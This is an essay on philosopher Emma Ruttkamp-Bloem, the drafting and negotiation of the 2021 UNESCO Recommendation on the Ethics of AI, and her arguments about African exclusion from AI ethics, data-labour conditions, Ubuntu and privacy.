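# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem on global AI ethics and the UNESCO Recommendation

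## Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and the drafting of the Recommendation

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is a South African philosopher of science and technology who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Pretoria. She chaired the international group of experts that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of values, principles and policies for AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. Companies, professional bodies and regional organisations had already published many AI guidelines, but this was the first negotiated by governments from every part of the world. From October 2023 to September 2024 she also sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

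Ruttkamp-Bloem is a philosopher of science who studies scientific realism, the question of whether successful theories describe the world as it is. Her work on AI covers social robots, autonomous weapons and fairness in machine learning. In April 2020 the University of Pretoria announced in *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020) that she had joined COMEST, the standing commission of 18 experts that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science. She already led the AI ethics group at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, a network across six South African universities. She was COMEST's rapporteur in 2022 and, according to a biography from HCSS, a Dutch think tank, its chair by late 2023. UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) lists her membership as running to 2027. She was head of Pretoria's philosophy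 department in April 2024, when she gave an interview for TUM IEAI's *Reflections on AI* (2024). In May 2026 ASSAf, South Africa's academy of science, listed her as a Pretoria philosopher on the steering committee of its AI forum.

### What a UNESCO recommendation obliges states to do

A UNESCO recommendation places very little legal obligation on states. Unlike a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, a recommendation needs no ratification. The General Conference, where all member states sit, sets out principles and norms and invites governments to apply them through whatever laws or other steps their constitutions allow. UNESCO told the experts in *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) that it would also invite states to report on their measures, generally every four years. Lawyers call this soft law, meaning international norms that states agree to but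 cannot be legally compelled to follow. The hope is that governments will carry the wording over into binding national laws.

### The drafting, March 2020 to November 2021

UNESCO's General Conference ordered the work in November 2019, after COMEST produced a preliminary study. In March 2020 Director-General Audrey Azoulay appointed 24 specialists to an Ad Hoc Expert Group, four from each of UNESCO's six regional groups of states. The balance mattered to Ruttkamp-Bloem. In Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview from the drafting period, she complained that earlier guidelines had all come from the Global North, with at most one African contributor. Meanwhile, the Global South (the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, and much of Asia and the Pacific, which have less say in setting technology rules) had supplied data and labour.

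The experts started with a working document from UNESCO's staff, dated 10 April 2020, which contained a provisional outline of the text and long tables of candidate principles and policy actions. The pandemic forced the group to meet online. After about six weeks of work, it had a complete first version, which appeared on 15 May as UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020).

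During the summer consultation, more than 800 people and organisations responded online, over 500 people joined regional meetings, and about 500 more took part in workshops that partner organisations ran for citizens and interest groups. Together they produced more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the experts finished on 7 September. The experts had rewritten much of the May version. Its preamble had described poorer countries as underrepresented in the debate about AI ethics, and they added that these countries "have their own capacity". They also wrote that the framework should give societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies", a phrase that stayed in the final text. Most ethics guidelines, by contrast, assume that the technology is coming and focus on how to manage it.

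The text then passed to governments. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments by the end of December 2020, and UNESCO's secretariat spent January and February working them in. Delegates met online in two sessions, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. About 300 participants represented 102 member states, and the United States, then not a UNESCO member, attended as an observer. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that the April session covered only a small part of the draft, and that between the sessions 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on another 108 paragraphs, for which states had submitted over 300 amendments.

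Some disputes were about law. States agreed to stop describing access to information as a right but continued to describe privacy as one. Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, and the other delegations refused. Japan thought it unwise to rule out legal personality for AI systems, but the sentence ruling it out was kept.

The text's lack of legal force helped those who wanted to keep it strong. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority replied that a non-binding document did not affect national law. Russia later proposed that states should apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was obvious and accepted it. In the last debate, about the role of business, delegates treated the new phrase as a reason not to soften the text much further, but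 they still softened it. The experts had wanted states to "ensure assumption of responsibilities by all stakeholders", including private companies. In the final wording, states "engage" those stakeholders so that they "play their respective roles".

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. Three days later, Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) objected that some of the 193 member states that had just advised against using AI for mass surveillance were known to practise it.

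### What the states agreed to

In the adopted text UNESCO (2021) sets out four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy, running from the general to the practical. The values are human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and life in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The principles turn these into rules of conduct:

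- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- adaptive governance with many participants

The policy areas set out what governments should do. The first is ethical impact assessment, in which a government examines an AI system's likely effects on rights, labour, the environment and vulnerable people. The other ten are governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

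The principle of proportionality sets the strictest limits. Under it, anyone choosing to use an AI system should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and has a rigorous scientific basis. The same paragraph ends with a sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance that was not in the experts' September 2020 version of it. The adopted text also adds, under human oversight, that as a rule people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The changes made to the experts' draft therefore did not all weaken it.

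States declined to fix a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. The Recommendation instead covers systems that can process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically through reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Delegates argued over whether to call these systems technological or socio-technological, and agreed to use neither adjective. The description is broad enough to cover chatbots without amendment, even though ChatGPT came out a year after the Recommendation was adopted. But it is too loose to establish which systems a rule covers, so any country that writes a statute still has to specify that.

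The Recommendation addresses low- and middle-income countries throughout. The preamble keeps the experts' point that these countries have capacity of their own but have had too small a part in the debate. Paragraph 21 calls for efforts to overcome, "and never take advantage of", missing infrastructure, skills and laws. The section on fairness gives the most technologically advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced", where the experts had written "obligation". UNESCO also undertook to develop a readiness assessment, which examines how well a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure equip it to apply the Recommendation. The assessment is open to "interested Member States", a phrase to which delegates added "interested" during the negotiations. None of these provisions comes with funding or a deadline.

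### How "living in harmony" became something else

Ruttkamp-Bloem has used the fourth value to show what a geographically balanced group could do. She told the Rathenau Instituut that the experts combined ideas from Africa, Latin America and Asia into a new value, at first called "living in harmony". The African part was Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition in which a person becomes a person through relations with others. It follows, she said, that if she denies another human being's dignity, she denies her own. The idea of harmonious coexistence between people and nature came from Latin America and Asia. Elsewhere she has named Buddhism and Taoism among the sources. She thought Europeans had not written such things down because they took them for granted.

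Three versions of the passage survive, and the wording moved at each step.

| | 15 May 2020 | 7 September 2020 | 23 November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | "is diminished when others are diminished in any way" | "is diminished when others are diminished in any way" | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
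| Where solidarity should lead | No such sentence | "consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment" | "care for others and the natural environment" |
| What AI must not threaten | "the harmonious coexistence between humans and the natural environment" | "the harmonious coexistence between humans, non-humans, and the natural environment" | "the coexistence between humans, other living beings and the natural environment" |

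The experts themselves made the September changes, which broadened the idea. They added peace to the title, included animals in the community, and wrote a new sentence describing "an organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity". That phrase is far from the usual language of intergovernmental documents, but the negotiators kept it word for word.

By November 2021 the words "harmony" and "harmonious" had been removed from all three paragraphs, along with the warning about harm to "humankind as a collective". Justice, equity and inclusiveness were added, as was a clause requiring consistency with human rights. States also added "freedom and autonomous decision-making" to the things that AI must not undermine.

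The change in the second row of the table makes the phrasing more cheerful, but it also alters the claim. Under the 2020 wording, a loss to any one person is a loss to the whole, so nobody can treat a stranger's humiliation as somebody else's problem. This is very close to Ruttkamp-Bloem's explanation of Ubuntu. Under the 2021 wording, the whole will thrive if all its parts can. It doesn't specify what happens to the whole when some of them cannot, so a reader could accept it while believing that a society does perfectly well with a few people left out.

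UNESCO's record of the negotiations does not attribute the new title or the new sentence to any state. They must have been added after September 2020, either when the secretariat incorporated the written comments or during the talks. The record contains one exchange about the passage, in which the United Kingdom asked for the source of paragraph 23, the one about the greater whole. The answer was Ubuntu, with references to three scholars of African thought, including John Mbiti and his formula "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". None of the three versions of the passage contains the word Ubuntu, so this reply is the official acknowledgement that the passage draws on it.

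The edits offer some clues about motive. "Harmony" and "consensus" can sound like demands for conformity, and the states that removed them added freedom and autonomy. The 2020 drafts also cited the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles among their precedents, but these were no longer listed by June 2021, which may be a coincidence. Elsewhere in the talks, many delegations wanted human rights law to take precedence over every other source, which would explain the new clause on consistency with rights. All of this is inference, and the evidence fits about equally well with the more mundane explanation that a drafter in the secretariat thought "harmony" too vague for a legal text.

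Ruttkamp-Bloem has called the result a solid compromise that unfortunately lost a fair measure of its cultural content in translation. She blames a tendency to assume that only Western terms are safe under international law, a complaint that is part of her wider argument about culture and AI ethics. The drafts support her claim about the sentence on the greater whole. Her claim is harder to defend for the full passage, which still includes interconnectedness, the greater whole, the bond of solidarity and the place of other living beings.

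### What the chair controlled

Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired the group and often speaks about the Recommendation, but the procedure did not give her the power to make the text an official statement of her own philosophy. The General Conference set the task, the Director-General picked the 24 members, and UNESCO instructed them to write the draft collectively. In Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, which reported her election, she described the main job of the bureau, the small committee that steers the group, as finding efficient ways to "include and reflect the expertise and contribution of every member". A chair can decide how a discussion runs and speak for the group afterwards, but she has only one voice among 24 on the substance and no vote once governments take over. The intergovernmental meeting had its own chairman, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait.

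The expert group's later draft gave trustworthiness less prominence than Ruttkamp-Bloem did. Asked for the most important issue from an African perspective, she told the Rathenau Instituut that trustworthiness should count as more than a technical property such as accuracy or robustness. She said it also meant respect for users, whose trust companies had to earn anew in every context. In May 2020 the experts had listed trustworthiness as a separate value and defined it in the same way, as a "socio-technical concept". By September they had removed it from the list and dropped the definition, and an introductory paragraph instead described trustworthiness as the expected outcome of applying the principles.

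She had even less influence with governments. In their September preamble, the experts wrote that ethical values "can powerfully shape" policy measures and legal norms, especially where the law was unclear or did not yet exist. She cared about this point, and had told the Rathenau Instituut that values should guide the making of law and that ethics moves faster than international law can. Some delegations feared that governments might use ethics to push human rights law aside. UNESCO records that the chair of the expert group explained the intention behind the paragraph and assured them that nobody meant to replace law. The delegates still insisted on clearly ranking human rights law first.

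In the adopted version, ethical values "can help develop and implement" such norms. A neighbouring paragraph had listed ethics first among the foundations of any framework for AI, but now lists it third, after legal frameworks and human rights. States kept the experts' description of ethics as "a dynamic basis" for judging technology, an idea Ruttkamp-Bloem has defended under her own name, but cut the preceding words, which distinguished ethics from law and human rights.

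## Her argument that excluding Africa from AI ethics does harm

Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint that negotiators feel safe only with Western terms is part of a longer argument in her 2023 book chapter on AI ethics in Africa. In outline, she argues that a country gets the full benefit of AI only if people adopt it, and that people adopt technology they trust. They are more likely to trust it, and to follow the rules about it, if they recognise the terms of those rules and helped choose them. In her view, Africans have had very little part in choosing the rules, so the rules fit African societies badly and companies exploit the gaps. AI systems also treat Africans worse, which makes it easier to exclude them again. She proposes a form of AI ethics that keeps adapting to technology and context, and that gives African thinkers proper credit as sources of ethical ideas.

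### Exclusion as epistemic injustice

Her central concept is epistemic injustice, which the British philosopher Miranda Fricker described in 2007 as wronging people as knowers. It has two forms. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credit than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. For example, a conference reviewer might doubt a sound paper because its author works in Lagos. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the concepts to understand or explain their own experience because their group had little part in shaping the common vocabulary. Fricker's best-known example is women who suffered sexual harassment before it had a name.

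Ruttkamp-Bloem holds that excluding African academics and practitioners from supposedly global AI debates involves both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, a detailed critique of this line of thought, classes it as testimonial injustice because people are left out on account of their identity. That seems too narrow. Ruttkamp-Bloem's remedies include inviting more African speakers and recognising existing expertise, but also making travel to the North easier. A researcher whose visa never arrives is excluded even though nobody has disbelieved them. If this happens to enough researchers, others settle the field's vocabulary without them, which is much closer to hermeneutical injustice.

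A study of nearly 6,000 publications on AI ethics, led by Abdullah Hasan Safir, provides some evidence of the exclusion. It found that the field sidelines voices from the Global South, according to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025). But testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a publication count can't separate prejudice from shortages of money, time and university posts. Ruttkamp-Bloem concedes in a footnote that UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done a lot to include Africans, but she considers them exceptions.

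She also complains that outsiders overlook the AI work that Africans already do, and lists about a dozen initiatives, including Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language technology for African languages. Outsiders may now be paying a little more attention. In United Nations University's *Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI that Works for All*, the researcher Georgina Curto presents African grassroots communities as models for other regions.

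### The feedback loop

Ruttkamp-Bloem's boldest claim is that exclusion and harmful AI systems make each other worse. She divides the harms into two kinds, following a 2017 lecture by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordination along lines such as race, class or gender, as when an image generator draws every African as a poor villager. Allocation harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a loan.

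She links testimonial injustice to representational harm, and hermeneutical injustice to allocation harm, but says little about the mechanism. Presumably, developers who discount what African colleagues tell them release systems that depict Africans wrongly or insultingly, and those depictions reinforce the prejudice that made the developers discount their colleagues. Hermeneutical injustice and allocation harm presumably reinforce each other through education, which she counts among the resources that people can be denied. People who miss out on good schooling have fewer means of naming what an AI system has done to them, so their complaints don't reach the designers in a usable form, and the next system excludes them again.

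She has not measured any of this. She calls the connection "probable" and writes that an analysis of whole social systems, of the kind Crawford recommends, "may very well show" the loop. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) also lists the Global South's exclusion from AI governance as a source of epistemic injustice, but classifying an injustice does not show that it causes biased systems.

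Safir's study covers only the exclusion. A real test would need data on both directions of each loop. For the effect of exclusion on systems, researchers could compare otherwise similar development teams with and without Africans in positions of authority, and count the errors and stereotypes about Africans in what they release. For the effect of systems on exclusion, they could show reviewers stereotyped AI output and then ask them to grade identical papers under African and European affiliations. Testing the education loop would require following people for years, to see whether those with less schooling contest fewer automated decisions and whether later systems serve them worse as a result. Poverty is the obvious rival explanation, since it could cause both low representation and bad service without any loop.

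### Labour, data and a medical app

The chapter also describes Africa as a place where technology companies practise ethics dumping, which means moving ethically doubtful work or products to countries with weak rules. Ruttkamp-Bloem gave three examples in her interview with the Rathenau Instituut.

The first was labour. Self-driving cars are trained on images in which people have marked the cars, pedestrians and trees. She said companies had this work done in West Africa, in sweatshop-like conditions and for almost no pay, by workers who would never have access to the technology they were helping to build.

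Recent reporting from Cameroon, just to the east, is close to her description. In Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026), the journalist Inès Marie Nga follows "Boris", a student who spends his evenings in an internet café in Yaoundé, where an old generator keeps the connection running through power cuts. He teaches AI systems to recognise cars and pedestrians, and he can earn less than a dollar for four hours of this work, with no contract or social protection, Nga writes in Flamman's *Bakom AI-miraklet sitter Boris i mörkret*. Both articles are by Nga and about the same man, so they count as one case.

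The work in Kenya is better documented and better paid. CBS News describes Kenyans who spend eight hours a day drawing boxes around objects in photos and videos. They earned about $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax from Sama, an American outsourcing company, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, according to BusinessDay. Sama calls the wage fair for the region. According to a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development agency, summarised in Outsource Accelerator's *Kenyan, Ugandan AI workers face low pay despite expertise*, many skilled AI workers in Kenya and Uganda earn less than $2 an hour for repetitive tasks.

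Not every worker agrees with her picture. A supervisor at Sama's branch in Gulu, Uganda, where the work includes three-dimensional analysis of traffic scenes, told DW that the salary was good. It was around 20% above the €150 that untrained workers usually make, and came with free accident and health insurance. He was in charge of 418 people and is not a neutral source, but his comparison with local wages is fair. "Almost nothing" is an accurate description of what Boris earns from piecework but an exaggeration for Gulu. However, Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that has assessed Sama twice, associates data work in general with insecure contracts, low wages and limited protections.

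Whether this is ethics dumping depends on why companies send the work there. AFP (2025) reported that Kenya has no law on data annotation. Many other countries have none either, and AFP also interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Cheap labour explains the location at least as well as weak AI regulation does, and Boris would probably gain more from ordinary labour law than from an ethics guideline. Kenyan workers founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025, after finding it difficult to set up a union, and it had 800 members within months. One of the founders said in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that most members keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that the association has since helped to survey pay and conditions during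 Meta's withdrawal from Kenya.

As her second example, she said that Africans own none of the data that Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber collect from them. CyberBRICS (2026) similarly complains that platforms routinely train AI on the data of users in the Global South without transparency or proper compensation. It adds that in July 2024, 14 of the 15 largest AI companies by market value were American and the other was Israeli. Those figures show where the profits go, but not that Africans have a worse legal claim to their data than anyone else. American users don't own what Facebook collects about them either. The African grievance is better described as a lack of bargaining power, because American users at least live in a country that taxes these companies and can regulate them at home. Masakhane's principles, which Ruttkamp-Bloem quotes with approval, go further by demanding that Africans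 decide which data represents their communities and keep "ultimate ownership" of it.

Her third example was a "digital doctor" app introduced in Tanzania. She said it was worthless at first because all its data came from the Global North, and that it took almost two years to become useful. She didn't name the app. The closest public match is a symptom checker from the German company Ada Health, though she may have meant another product. Ada Health (2019) announced a Swahili version made with Muhimbili University in Dar es Salaam. The company had adjusted 160 disease models, including malaria and HIV, to conditions in East Africa, compared with 20 for the Romanian version launched the same day. The app also explains the standard Swahili term for inflammation, "inflamesheni", in brackets because it means little to people who don't speak English.

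If this was the app she meant, "dumped" is unfair, because the company adapted it extensively before the launch. But the amount of adaptation supports her underlying point, as do people with a strong commercial reason to deny it. In *Investigating the Potential for Clinical Decision Support in Sub-Saharan Africa With AFYA*, a trial plan by staff of Ada and Muhimbili, Schmude, Salim and colleagues (2022) warn that one "cannot simply extrapolate" from rich countries' data to poorer ones.

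Newer systems complicate this argument. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of likely mistakes. It runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that nobody had retrained for Kenya. Penda instead put Kenyan clinical guidelines and local context into the model's instructions, and spent months adjusting the warnings with its own staff. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A randomised trial of more than 9,600 patients followed in 2026. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions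 but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it.

So a model from elsewhere can help African clinicians if local people have the authority and time to change how it works. This example is less gloomy than her Tanzanian story, but it fits her demand that Africans take part at every stage of a system's life.

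### Trust as respect for users

The medical examples also bear on her view that trustworthiness means respect for users as well as technical reliability. She connects it to privacy, diversity and human oversight, and warned the Rathenau Instituut that a government can meet every technical requirement and still leave people unable to trust AI. An accurate diagnostic app could be untrustworthy by her standard if its explanations used words its users didn't know, or if it sent their records abroad without telling them.

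*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) develops a similar idea from African communitarian ethics, in which trust grows from long relationships. On that view, a certificate issued before launch can't establish trust, because the relationship has barely begun.

Her chapter makes the stronger claim that trust and full adoption are both necessary and sufficient for realising the benefits of AI. The Kenyan results count against their being sufficient. Every clinician with AI Consult who answered a survey said that it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial, yet neither study found a significant improvement in patient outcomes. It is also doubtful that they are necessary, since people often use systems they distrust when a bank or a government office offers no alternative. These objections do not affect her definition, because it concerns what companies owe to users, and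 they would owe it even if disrespectful products sold well.

### Rights, duties and privacy

Western guidelines usually describe what people are owed in terms of individual rights. Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that this may fit African moral thought badly, because much of that thought begins with duties and with the community. She is asking how people interpret human rights, not claiming that Africans do without them or should.

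She describes African positions that differ in how much room they make for individual rights. The Nigerian political scientist Claude Ake recognised only communal duties, while philosophers such as Kwasi Wiredu and Thaddeus Metz accept individual rights to varying degrees. She gives most space to the moderate communitarianism of the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye. For Gyekye, people are social by nature. They do not join a community as they might join a club, because their relationships have already made them who they are. But he gives the individual and the community equal moral status, since neither can exist without the other. The common good therefore consists of goods that everyone needs, such as peace, dignity and respect, rather than the sum of what separate people happen to want.

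Individuals do have rights on this account, and they need them to realise themselves. But they may not use those rights in ways that damage shared values such as peace and solidarity, and they owe one another care. Ruttkamp-Bloem's summary is unclear about whether communal values outweigh individual rights, which anyone drafting a law would need to know. She first reports that Gyekye gives the individual and the community equal standing, and then that communal values such as compassion matter more than individual rights.

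The South African philosopher Motsamai Molefe goes further. He starts from human dependency, whereas a common Western account holds that human rights protect a person's ability to choose and pursue her own ends. In his view, a person achieves full personhood by responding to other people's needs, and can do so only in a society that meets basic needs. Duties to others therefore "take priority even over rights".

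Privacy shows what difference this could make. Ruttkamp-Bloem told TUM IEAI that a collectivist tradition will "unpack" privacy differently from an individualist one, but still take it seriously. She did not give a worked example, but suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic model on a village's health records. On the individualist reading, each patient controls her own record, and the hospital needs her consent. On the communal reading, her record also reveals things about her relatives and neighbours, so the hospital owes a duty of care to all of them, and the village as a whole should have a say and a share in the benefits. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes similar proposals, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource.

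The communal reading can protect people better, because a company might collect a valid signature from every villager and still publish results that mark the whole village as diseased. But if the elders agree and one woman refuses, her refusal is enough to keep her record out only when consent is individual. When duties come first, the elders can tell her that she is failing her neighbours.

Feminist critics within African ethics have raised this worry. The University of Cape Town article discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who argue that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu may reproduce the marginalisation that Ubuntu is supposed to remedy. Ruttkamp-Bloem's chapter does not answer them directly, but she insists that every member of a community should take part in interpreting its values, which would include the woman who refuses. When she talked to the Rathenau Instituut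 about Johannesburg's surveillance cameras, she hoped that more people would demand to know what happens to the footage and say, "This is my basic right". She was appealing to individual rights, and it is hard to see what would have served her better there.

### How African, and how precise, is Ubuntu?

Ruttkamp-Bloem admits that it is risky to write about Africa "as if it is a homogeneous whole", but does so to make general observations. Yilma thinks the risk is serious. Ubuntu comes from southern Africa, and Metz's widely used definition of African ethics leaves out about a dozen North African countries. Even South Africa, which mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993, dropped it from the present one. Yilma also doubts that the tradition has survived urbanisation. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) presents the opposite view, that Ubuntu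 remains influential across the continent despite growing individualism.

Work on other traditions suggests a way to repair her argument. *AI4people*, a study of the ethics of the Ga people of Ghana, treats Ubuntu as central to Ga thought but also draws principles from a Ga ceremony for newborn children. Her argument requires only that many African communities would recognise rules more readily in some terms than in others, not that Ubuntu is universal in Africa. Researchers can identify those terms through local studies like this one. Her account of the West needs similar care, and she grants in another footnote that the West has communitarian philosophers too.

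Yilma's other objection is that Ubuntu is too vague to guide anyone. A developer who learns that a person is a person through others still doesn't know what to build. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 called for ethics guidelines that "respect" values such as Ubuntu, without explaining what that would involve. Yilma also examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found traces of Ubuntu only in Benin's. It lists people, the planet, peace and solidarity among its key concepts but never uses the word "Ubuntu". The sample was small and limited to countries that had published a strategy in English.

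This fits poorly with Ruttkamp-Bloem's prediction that people will follow rules better when the rules use familiar terms. African governments had the chance to write such rules but mostly took their terms from international guidelines. She could answer that this is hermeneutical injustice, since officials use the only vocabulary that is taken seriously. That may be true, but if the theory counts both the presence and the absence of Ubuntu as confirmation, neither is good evidence for it. In *AI “Ethics Shopping” and “Governance Shrinking” in Africa*, Nkwo and Adamu suggest a less flattering explanation, that African governments as well as Western-led companies may be picking whichever principles suit them.

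She has a better reply on vagueness. "Fairness" and "dignity" were also vague until courts, regulators and engineers spent years arguing about them, and her chapter calls for a protocol under which cultures would do that work together. Masakhane has already done some of it. Its list begins with Ubuntu and goes on to data ownership, openness and reproducible research, which a team can check.

### The limit set by international law

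Ruttkamp-Bloem says communities may interpret shared values in their own terms, but "always within the confines of International Law". Her complaint about the rewording of "living in harmony" is consistent with this condition, since she did not object to the law itself.

The condition leaves communities a fair amount of room to choose a rule's wording and the reasons behind it. They can also add collective protections to individual ones, so that the hospital needs the village's agreement as well as each patient's. Some balancing is possible too, because privacy is not an absolute right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with it, and societies can reasonably differ about what is arbitrary. The law also includes duties, since the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights lists individuals' duties to family and society alongside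 their rights.

The condition rules out letting the elders' decision simply cancel the woman's refusal. Gyekye's theory is compatible with this if the individual's standing really is equal. Molefe's is compatible only if the priority of duties explains where rights come from and does not decide which prevails when duties and rights conflict. Ruttkamp-Bloem uses both philosophers without saying which reading of Molefe she accepts.

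Other African scholars would say she concedes too much. In *From epistemic injustice to epistemic justice*, Mdhlane and Masisi, both at her university, argue that ethical frameworks which pass for neutral and universal reproduce epistemic injustice, and they want "epistemic sovereignty" instead. Research ICT Africa's *The future of AI in Africa must be just* warns against letting talk of ethical AI overshadow more basic questions of justice, such as who owns the technology and who profits from it. Ruttkamp-Bloem has a practical argument against full sovereignty. She told TUM IEAI that international regulation is sometimes the only protection people will have, and the woman in the village, outvoted by her elders, is one of those people.

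## What the Recommendation has changed since 2021

In *The quest for actionable AI ethics* (2020), published the year she began chairing the drafting of the Recommendation, Ruttkamp-Bloem wrote that AI ethics guidelines on the whole "seem to have no significant impact on AI practices" and that trustworthy AI might end up as no more than "a nice ideal". In a keynote abstract in *Keynote Speakers* (2025), from the programme of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, she called most of the principle documents from the years up to about 2020 "basically impactless".

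She could believe that most guidelines fail and, without contradiction, try to write a better one. The Recommendation also had an advantage over a company's code of ethics because the governments that negotiated it could turn it into law. But to answer her complaint, it must meet the demanding standard of having changed how people build, buy and use AI.

### Habits instead of lists

Her 2020 remedy has two parts, the first of which is concrete research that crosses disciplines. Suppose a hospital's model ranks patients by urgency and underrates the urgency of patients from distant villages. A statistician can find the error, but it may take a doctor to explain that these patients arrive late and have thin medical records, and a lawyer or philosopher to work out what a fair ranking would be. Universities still tend to train these people separately. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI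 Governance in Higher Education*, describe courses in which engineers learn to build systems, lawyers study compliance and social scientists study the effects on society, with little contact between them. They also report a lack of robust evidence about which ways of teaching AI ethics work, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on education.

The second part is virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle in which good conduct comes from character traits people acquire through practice. Ruttkamp-Bloem wants everyone involved with AI to be able to take responsibility for their own actions and hold others accountable for theirs. For example, an engineer with a habit of honesty will mention that the data for a bias test came from the wrong country, even if running the test is enough to satisfy the rule that requires it.

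One experiment supports her account of the problem, though not her solution. In 2018 McNamara and colleagues asked software developers and students ethical questions about technology soon after showing some of them a professional code of ethics. The code made no noticeable difference to their answers. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a paper on including animals in such guidelines, cites this result as a reason not to overstate the influence of guidelines, but suggests that they may work indirectly by starting conversations. Participants read the code only once, so the experiment is a poor test of habits, which take years to form. Structured group discussion of real cases might help to form them, but it takes time and a skilled facilitator, and junior engineers would still have to answer to the managers who set their deadlines.

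Ruttkamp-Bloem calls the intended result AI ethics capital. Her definition begins with individuals' knowledge and skills, which drive their "ethical habits" and inform a country's guidelines. Those guidelines then help create personal, social and economic wellbeing. The idea explains why two countries could adopt the same text with very different results. For example, a ministry with nobody who can question a supplier's accuracy figures will get little from a rule requiring accurate systems. But she gives no unit for measuring this capital, and she includes its benefits in the definition, so nobody can use the definition as it stands to test whether more capital leads to more wellbeing.

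She also treats ethics as an activity. In her terms, a moral problem concerns the right thing to do, while an ethical problem concerns how best to reason towards an answer. Dynamic ethics is the continuing use of that reasoning as technology and circumstances change. For example, people who agreed years ago on what counts as consent to data collection would have to think again about someone who confides in a chatbot every night for months, and they might need a new rule even if they value privacy as much as before.

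A company can relax its own rules and call this adapting to circumstances, so dynamic ethics needs a procedure for deciding who may revise a standard and which standard applies in the meantime. Ruttkamp-Bloem partly addresses this by insisting that the people affected take part. She says less about when the reasoning should stop and a rule should become binding.

Her emphasis has shifted. In her 2023 chapter on Africa, she wanted dynamic ethics to drive regulation. In the 2025 abstract, she says that the field first asked what the principles were, then how to apply them, and should now ask why it is doing ethics. She answers that it should build resilience against harm and find the conditions under which societies can thrive with AI, "rather than being focused on regulating the technology". In 2026 she gave a keynote, *AI Ethics as Design for Resistance*, at the 4TU.Ethics conference *Technology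 Ethics in Turbulent Times* in the Netherlands.

### The vocabulary of AI policy

In *Re-imagining Current AI Ethics Policy Debates*, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Jembere and colleagues (2022) argue that AI ethics is ineffective partly because of its language, which they call "Cartesian". The word refers to René Descartes, who separated the thinking mind from the physical world. The equivalent in AI policy is to separate a person with settled values from a tool, and to see ethics as keeping the person in charge.

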